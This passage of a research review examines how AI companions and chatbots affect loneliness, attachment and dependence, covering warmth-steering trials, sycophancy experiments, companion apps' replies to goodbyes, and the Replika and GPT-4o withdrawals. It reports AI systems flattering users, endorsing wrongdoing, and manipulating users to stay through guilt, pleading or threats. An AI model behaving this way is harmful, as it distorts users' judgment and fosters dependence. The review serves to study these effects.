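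Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Feeling heard may therefore explain why people feel better that evening, but something else seems necessary for them to be less lonely two weeks later. Li suggests it is the chance to give support as well as receive it, since students responded with less empathy to Sam than to a person. A more practical explanation is that another student can invite you to a study group. A third of those in the human group exchanged contact details, so they still had someone to text after the study ended.

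De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting and any lapse in Sam's memory would both favour the human partners. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with. Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. A New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a decline in loneliness, according to Osmonbekov. Such a decline is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because loneliness also fell among the controls studied by De Freitas and colleagues.

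AI can also help people talk to each other. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, while the other half used AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Turkle calls it a myth that people use chatbots to practise for difficult conversations, but this experiment suggests otherwise. So the woman with the email might do better to ask ChatGPT how to begin talking to her colleague than to ask it for sympathy.

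### Who is affected differently

We can learn little about how lonely people are from how long they spend with a companion. Among the active users in *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), loneliness had a correlation of only 0.10 with session length, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. Loneliness had a correlation of 0.53 with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, which accounted for about 28% of the variation. These figures come from a single survey, so they can't show what causes what.

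In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (November 2026), Sahandi and Banks used another one-off survey to sort 467 people who talk to AI socially into five profiles based on similar answers. The profiles ranged from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more cared for and closer to someone, but loneliness differed only weakly between the profiles. Perhaps AI meets an immediate need without making people less lonely. Or perhaps lonelier people form closer bonds, and the relief brings them back to about the same level of loneliness as everyone else. The researchers would need to survey the same people again to tell these explanations apart.

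About three-quarters of participants in this survey named a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as their companion. People could also have a deep bond with an AI without thinking it had a mind, which supports Turkle's view that knowing an AI is a program doesn't stop people from becoming attached to it.

Psychologists use the word "attachment" for a bond with someone a person turns to for safety. De Freitas argues that people's bonds with AI companions show all four usual signs of attachment: users keep the companion close, miss it when it is gone, go to it for comfort, and gain the confidence to do things in the rest of their lives. In one study he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Only the last sign, added confidence, would count as augmentation,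 and he considers the evidence for it the weakest.

Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active companion users to test whether the link between loneliness and intimacy with an AI depends on age and on how insecure people feel in relationships generally. Their data also come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether insecure people are more likely to be harmed.

It is also unclear whether vulnerable people are affected most. In an earlier study of Character.AI, Stanford researchers found that AI companionship might reinforce loneliness in people with few social ties, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). But in Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot group, the 31 people with poorer mental health, more loneliness and lower self-esteem did not report greater effects on their social lives than the other 47. The findings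 might differ because the Stanford researchers observed people who had chosen a companion, while Guingrich and Graziano assigned one. A comparison between 31 people and 47 could also easily miss a real effect.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, another paper from November 2026, Nguyen, Li and colleagues define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. This is close to what we have been calling emotional dependence. They looked for 14 signs of overreliance in 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out role-play.

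At least one sign appeared in 72 of the conversations (63.2%), but evidence of harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). A safety system that intervened at every sign would interrupt most users, including many who showed no evidence of harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for patterns that recur and combine, such as repeated requests for support along with distress and falling confidence in one's own judgment.

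Their data show what overreliance looks like better than they show how it develops. Only 63 participants had histories with usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours. Like OpenAI's search for signs of emotional reliance, the analysis misses any harm that users never mentioned.

What these studies can show depends largely on whether researchers or users decided who would talk to a chatbot:

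| Study | Design | Length | Sample | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long study | Daily chats, with a control group | 7 days | 2,198 chat sessions | Less loneliness after each chat, but no build-up of relief | Short-term effects of a conversation |
| Li and colleagues | Random assignment to a chatbot, a student or a journal | 2 weeks | 296 students | Only texting a student reduced loneliness | Whether a chatbot can match a willing stranger |
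| Guingrich and Graziano | Random assignment to Replika or word games | 21 days, with a later follow-up | 183 | No significant effect on loneliness; more people kept up the word games | Large average effects, but not small ones |
| Fréget and colleagues | Random assignment to daily personal chats or usual behaviour | 28 days | 12,365 | More loneliness and more dinners alone | Average effect of asking people to have such chats, but not whether AI or rumination caused it |
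| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys | 12 months | 2,149 | Isolation predicted chatbot use and, less consistently, the reverse | Which change came first, but not a definite cause |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys | About 12 months | 1,182, then 439 | Sustained use went with less human contact and lower well-being | How use persists, but not whether it displaced contact |
| Sahandi and Banks | One survey | One occasion | 467 | Closer bonds met more social needs, with little difference in loneliness | Differences between users, but not their causes |
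| Nguyen and colleagues | Analysis of donated chats | From hours to months | 110 users | Signs of overreliance in 63.2% of conversations, harm in 10.5% | What overreliance looks like, but not how common it is among all users |

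## Experiments that make the AI warmer or more flattering

The ChatGPT trial mainly varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. Other researchers have kept the underlying model the same and changed how much the chatbot acts like a friend and how readily it agrees with people. Their experiments show that these choices affect how attached people become to an AI and how willing they are to apologise after a quarrel.

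### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute on *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made versions of one language model that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The cool versions were formal and impersonal.

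Companies can change a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but a user can often undo these by saying something like "act more like a tool". The researchers therefore used steering, which changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a list of the same length, *v*, that would make replies warmer when added to the activations at one stage of the calculation, *h*. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *kv*, where *k* sets the strength. (This *k* is unrelated to the commissions in the washing machine example.) If *h* begins 2.0, 5.0 and *v* begins 1.0, −0.4, then at *k* = 0.5 the new list begins 2.5, 4.8. At *k* = 0 the model behaves as usual, and a negative *k* makes it cooler.

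To find *v*, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm and one cool answer to the same message. They then adjusted *v* using a score:

*S* = log [P(warm reply with *v*) / P(warm reply without *v*)] − log [P(cool reply with *v*) / P(cool reply without *v*)]

P is the probability that the model would write that reply. If adding *v* doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cool one, *S* is log 4. Training raised *S* when *v* was added and lowered it when *v* was subtracted, so the same list can make the model warmer or cooler.

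The main trial had 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Every weekday for four weeks, each person spent five to ten minutes talking to a model with *k* set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions a month later. Kirk and colleagues first reported 3,532 participants across both trials, but the later version of their paper counts 3,534.

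### Liking the AI and wanting it

The table compares people who had a warm model (*k* above zero) with people who had a cool one (*k* below zero). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cool, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
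| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relying on it for problems or advice | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Warmth made people more attached to the AI, but it didn't make them find the AI any more useful or improve their well-being. After four weeks, the warm and cool groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

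Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to get it again). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. This matters for dependence, which includes reliance that is hard to give up. If the woman with the email came back to ChatGPT every night because she enjoyed it more and more, that would show she valued it. But if she enjoyed it less each week and was sadder each time it ended, pleasure alone couldn't explain why she came back, and she might find it hard to stop.

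Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a gap. After the first conversation, people rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cool ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cool models more engaging. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, and faster with warmer models. Most of this rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Some may have been sad to lose a paid study that 93% of participants said they enjoyed, but that was true in every group, so it doesn't explain the difference between warm and cool models.

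Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially with warmer models. A growing bond with less excitement could also describe a good marriage, but Kirk and colleagues argue that a deepening relationship should bring understanding and other benefits.

The researchers also looked at changes in individuals. About 23% of participants became sadder about losing the AI while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of "dependency formation". One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm model rather than a cool one. The reported odds imply a rise from about 21% to 25%. The share was about 18% among people who discussed politics with a cool model and about 27% among those who discussed emotional topics with a warm one.

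These percentages make dependence look more common than the data justify. The researchers classified people by the direction of their trends, so even a slight rise in sadness and a slight fall in liking counted in the main analysis. Overall, 68% of participants became sadder and 41% liked the AI less. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both by chance, more than the 23% who did. So wanting and liking tended to move together in individuals, even though warmth widened the gap between them on average. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found no proof of true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

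Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% accepted, and they had reported much more sadness than those who declined. But the acceptance rate did not differ significantly on average between warm and cool models, so the evidence for a difference in attachment comes mainly from self-reports.

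People clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked it or how attached they became. This weakens the case for Shi and colleagues' proposed cap on memory, although four weeks of summaries may be a poor proxy for years of shared history.

The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed their emotional lives came to rely on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and their emotional health was slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) at the end of the month. Both groups talked to an AI, so the topic may explain part of the harm in the French trial.

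### The most attaching dose

Attachment did not rise in a straight line with *k*. It was highest at *k* = 0.5 and lower at *k* = 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

attachment = *a* + *bk* − *ck*² − *dk*³

with *b*, *c* and *d* all positive. With the invented values *a* = 40, *b* = 6, *c* = 3 and *d* = 4, attachment is 40 at *k* = 0, 41.75 at *k* = 0.5 and 39 at *k* = 1. The first half-step of warmth adds 1.75 points and the next removes 2.75. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that gushes or talks about its childhood may put people off.

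The study tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. The researchers also had another AI rate the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to *k* = 0.28. If that comparison holds, making such a model a little warmer would increase attachment, but making it much warmer would not.

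People also found the AI most engaging at 0.5. A company that adjusted its chatbot until users found it most engaging would therefore end up with roughly the version that creates the most attachment, even if no one intended that.

### An AI that takes your side

Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic. On standard tests, its sycophancy score was 37% at *k* = −1.5 and 89% at *k* = 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of *k*. Some of the attachment in the trial may therefore have come from agreement rather than friendliness.

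Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 87%. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 replies, though the researchers report the same pattern when they count the other replies in different ways.

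They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that you should take your rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

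The researchers chose posts for which the human rate was zero, so any independent judge would look lenient by comparison. They got similar results with paid raters as the baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to a letter in *Science*, they accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

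Next came three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint, they instructed one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Compared with people whose AI disapproved, those whose AI agreed:

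- rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, a 25% difference;
- were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, a 10% difference;
- trusted the AI 8% to 9% more;
- were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply, and the effects on judgment were larger. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

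Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them. This fits Turkle's observation that knowing how a machine works doesn't protect people from it. People also had trouble recognising flattery, according to Stanford University (2026), perhaps because it often sounds neutral. In one example, a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the AI replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand their relationship.

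The live experiment compared an AI that always took the user's side with one that always opposed it, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Nobody established who was at fault, either. The woman whose colleague took credit for her work would be right to think he had wronged her, and an assistant that called her unreasonable would help her no more than one that flattered her.

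### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, includes the missing neutral comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that agreed with them, one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

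At the end, people with the agreeing AI still preferred advice from friends and family, but by a smaller margin than people with the neutral one (a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). People with the agreeing AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). This supports Turkle's worry that chatbots make human relationships seem worse, but the effect was small, and satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes. This group did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less humble.

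The lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing other people with the AI. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, but with the agreeing AI the gap was only 0.13 points. The agreeing AI does not seem to have turned people against their friends. In an extra study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with it did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This is also a reason to suspect that the disapproving AI produced some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though those experiments asked people about their own conduct rather than the other person's.

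### From approval to reliance

Kirk's and Cheng's teams both suspect a feedback loop in which people rate warmth and agreement highly, companies train models on those ratings, and the resulting models make people rely on them more. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals". The experiments establish only parts of this loop.

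| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer warm or agreeing replies | In a test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose the agreeing AI over a neutral and a challenging one | Shown |
| Training on these preferences makes models warmer and more agreeable | Kirk and colleagues found rising warmth across 100 models | Inferred |
| Warmth and agreement increase reliance | Both increased what people said about their attachment or their intention to return | Shown for reports, not for later behaviour |
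| People who rely on an AI reward these traits more, which strengthens the next round of training | Sadder participants were keener on future AI companionship | Inferred |

None of these experiments tested the effect of training a model on users' ratings. Such training would produce the rise in warmth, but companies may also have made their models warmer on purpose. More flattery isn't inevitable either, since Anthropic reports halving sycophancy in relationship advice after measuring it.

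In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may select features that seem good at first and harm users later. In the British trial, people rated warm models 11 points more engaging after one conversation, almost three times the advantage after 20 conversations. Collecting ratings later would therefore weaken the incentive to make models warmer, but it wouldn't remove it, because people still preferred the warm models after a month. A company would also have to measure something other than enjoyment, such as well-being or how people get on with their friends.

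The last step is the least certain. People who were sadder to lose the AI may have been those who already liked the idea of an AI companion. The path dependence that Shi and colleagues describe is a plausible mechanism. To test this step, researchers would have to follow people's real choices and check whether the heaviest users also give the most approval to flattering replies.

### Small effects, older models and people in distress

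Most of these effects are modest. A difference of 6 points out of 100 in sadness, or 0.19 out of 7 in social satisfaction, would be hard to notice in any one person. Kirk's participants talked to the AI for about three hours at most, and Cheng's had a single conversation. Nobody knows whether the effects grow over years of daily use or level off. In Kirk and colleagues' second trial, one session with a warm model had no detectable effect on whether people wanted AI companionship a month later, so repetition seems to matter.

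The models are also old. Kirk and colleagues steered Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, and the other two teams used GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues measured endorsement rates between March and August 2025, so those rates may no longer describe the leading assistants. The findings about people are probably more durable, since people are unlikely to have stopped enjoying agreement. Newer models might be better at agreeing in ways that users don't recognise.

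These experiments don't imply that assistants should be cold. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the relief from loneliness came mainly from empathy, though it was brief. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

But warmth can be dangerous if it isolates someone. Shi and colleagues cite the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his family's testimony to the US Senate, ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The experiments can't show how often warmth helps or harms people in such distress, because their participants came from the general population, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts.

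Companies may be able to make an assistant both kind and honest. Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, and a friendly reply affected people's judgment of a quarrel no more than a machine-like one did. The effect depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. An assistant could therefore be gentle with the woman at eleven at night and still point out that it has heard only her side. That should protect her judgment, but if Kirk and colleagues are right about warmth, she might still become attached to the assistant.

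## How companion apps keep users, and what happens when a companion is withdrawn

Kirk and colleagues had to make a model warmer to study attachment, but companies already sell warm companions and usually earn more when users stay. When a user says goodbye, some of these companions try to keep them from leaving.

### Saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since users can just close the app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

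The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two members of the team judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Showed ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) | Yes |
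| Talkie | 114 (57%) | Yes |
| Replika | 62 (31%) | No |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) | No |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a well-being app. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. Both figures are shares of goodbyes, not of all conversations. If users of the other five apps say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, about 4% to 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

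The audit doesn't show that any company intended these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a language model can play a clingy character without being told to keep the user online. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training or developers' instructions, but Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid them.

### Why people stayed longer

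In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

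| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

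The paper reports that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The increase is so large because hardly anyone answered the ordinary farewell. The most effective reply, which hinted at one more thing, kept people for 82 extra seconds and about three extra messages.

Participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty or entertained they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, often to protest. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. After Jessie "grabbed" one person's arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

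In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't need an existing bond. But the researchers had told these participants to say goodbye, and people who choose to leave because they want to go to bed might react differently. Staying an extra minute and a half isn't dependence, and none of the experiments tested what happens when someone gets pleading messages every night for months, by which time guilt might matter much more.

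For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. One woman was about to delete Replika after an exam when its farewell made her doubt her decision. Another told a Character.AI character that she wanted to break up, and it threatened to kill itself. A user had based it on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have been part of the role, but it still frightened her.

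The researchers recruited people online and contacted some who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. But such behaviour isn't confined to companion apps, since six of the 16 people interviewed had relationships with general-purpose assistants. When one man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

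### What the company earns

An app funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay. If ads brought in one cent a minute, the 82 extra seconds would be worth about 1.4 cents. The hint also seems to do the company little harm. People rated it more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. The pleading reply and the "grabbed" arm made people much more inclined to do both, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued.

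A subscription company makes money by keeping customers, while long chats only add to its computing bill. People who would be sad to lose their bond with a companion have a very good reason not to cancel. Replika charged $19.99 a month for features that included making the companion a partner or spouse. An advertising-funded app earning one cent a minute would need almost 1,500 successful hints to match one monthly payment. So a subscription company has a strong reason to avoid replies that annoy people, but also to encourage attachment.

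Engagement targets can reward manipulation even when it brings in no money. If managers judge a product team by the length of conversations, a manipulative message that keeps someone talking will look like a success the same day, while any loss of trust may take months to appear. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people may become romantic when they already plan to talk for hours. But a company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations might unintentionally make it flirtatious.

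The audit of goodbyes doesn't show which source of income is worse. Of the three apps with ads, two had the highest rates of manipulation and the third, Chai, had the second lowest, after Flourish. It can also be hard to tell encouragement from manipulation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) counted 100 cases in which companion apps presented or restricted choices in ways that could work against users. The reviewers disagreed about eight of them, mostly over whether a way of raising engagement or revenue was bad enough to count.

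General-purpose assistants now face some of the same incentives as companion apps. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

### Feeling needed

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 posts that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. The users' emotional dependence resembled dependence in dysfunctional human relationships. Its distinguishing feature was "role-taking", in which users felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to. Users also went to Replika for comfort, and some found that it encouraged them to explore and grow.

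People usually depend on a product for what it does for them, but these users also felt they owed Replika something, so leaving could feel like abandoning someone. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. She came to think he might need company more than she did, because he could only feel alive while they were talking.

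This fits Turkle's observation that people love what they nurture. The Reddit posts predate today's much more fluent chatbots, so a companion doesn't have to be very capable to make someone feel needed. But people who post about their Replika are probably more attached than other users.

### Replika in February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data. It cited reports that minors could see sexual content, and it later fined Replika's maker, Luka. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without warning. About half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion, which now responded to flirting with "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.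 On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 restore the old version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. After the change, posts per day rose from 93 to 374, and the share that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so seasonal effects and routine complaints about updates are unlikely to explain the rise.

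Posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in Replika, and 40 of those 60 described losing Replika completely. The researchers say this part of their research was correlational and can't establish cause on its own.

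Researchers asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. If the companion became cold towards them, users expected to mourn it at an average of 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 if it stayed the same. The figure for the cold companion fell to 39 when users had the option to restore the old version. In another experiment, users imagined an upgrade that let their companion talk to thousands more people and be in love with more than 600 of them. They agreed that the new version was more capable, but still expected to mourn the change at an average of 40 points.

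In a survey of 120 Replika users, people expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more, and a pet more still. These answers suggest that users were attached to a particular relationship as well as to a useful product. The users were predicting their feelings, though, which people may do badly.

### GPT-4o in August 2025 and February 2026

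OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice:

- On August 7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.
- In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.
- On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. Developers could still use versions of it through OpenAI's programming interface.

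OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. By the second withdrawal, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since only paying users had that option and most ChatGPT users don't pay.

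Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One person said losing it without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. Another wrote of their companion, Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

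The user still had ChatGPT and could have kept calling the new model Rui, so they were apparently attached to the old model's personality rather than to a name or a product. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that a model's memory of earlier conversations had almost no effect on attachment.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, up to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could give two reasons, and many combined grief with practical objections.

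Neither study shows what share of ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people use a hashtag like #keep4o mainly because they want to keep the model. Some may also have exaggerated their grief to influence OpenAI.

### What the grief shows

Grief at losing an AI companion shows attachment and can be evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show whether the person was better off with the AI. A widow can grieve for a marriage that was good for her, and smokers suffer when they give up cigarettes even though smoking was bad for them.

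Researchers would need to follow people for months after a withdrawal, and compare them with similar people who kept their companion, to learn whether the companion had been helping them or displacing human company. If those who lost it started seeing more of their friends, that would suggest displacement. If they became lonelier and stayed that way, it had probably been helping them, or had left them with nobody else to turn to. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o compared posts and didn't follow individual users over time, so they can't distinguish these cases.

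Withdrawing a model can also hurt people and still be in their interests. OpenAI had already reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update made the model too flattering, and the company presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its removal. Their attachment would then make a flawed model harder to replace.

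Companies can still make a withdrawal less painful, and the experiment with imaginary updates suggests that they should let people go back to the old version. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, found that people who blamed the company and thought its change could be reversed got stuck trying to fix it. People found closure more easily when they ended the relationship themselves and knew it was final. These findings are compatible because being able to restore a companion is different from hoping the company will give in. OpenAI's first reversal gave users good reason for that hope, and posting peaked around the second withdrawal even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice.

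### Who controls the companion

A friend can leave too, but a company can change a companion's personality overnight, which no third party can do to a friend. Luka did this to its users' companions, and OpenAI could do it in the middle of a conversation. Users can't easily move a companion to another service if its personality depends on a model that only one company runs. Lai suggests that companies offer archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

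Adam Raine's parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and Sewell Setzer's mother made a similar allegation in court against Character.AI. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app maker. Character.AI had settled cases against it, which courts dismissed that month, but a settlement doesn't establish whether the claims were true. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, and five more complaints from private plaintiffs. The allegations in these cases, like the Raine family's, remain unproven.

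Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after these lawsuits and trouble raising revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Disney was to buy some of its assets for $20 million (KSTE, *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million*, 2026). A sale could give users' most private conversations to a company they never chose to confide in. A coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

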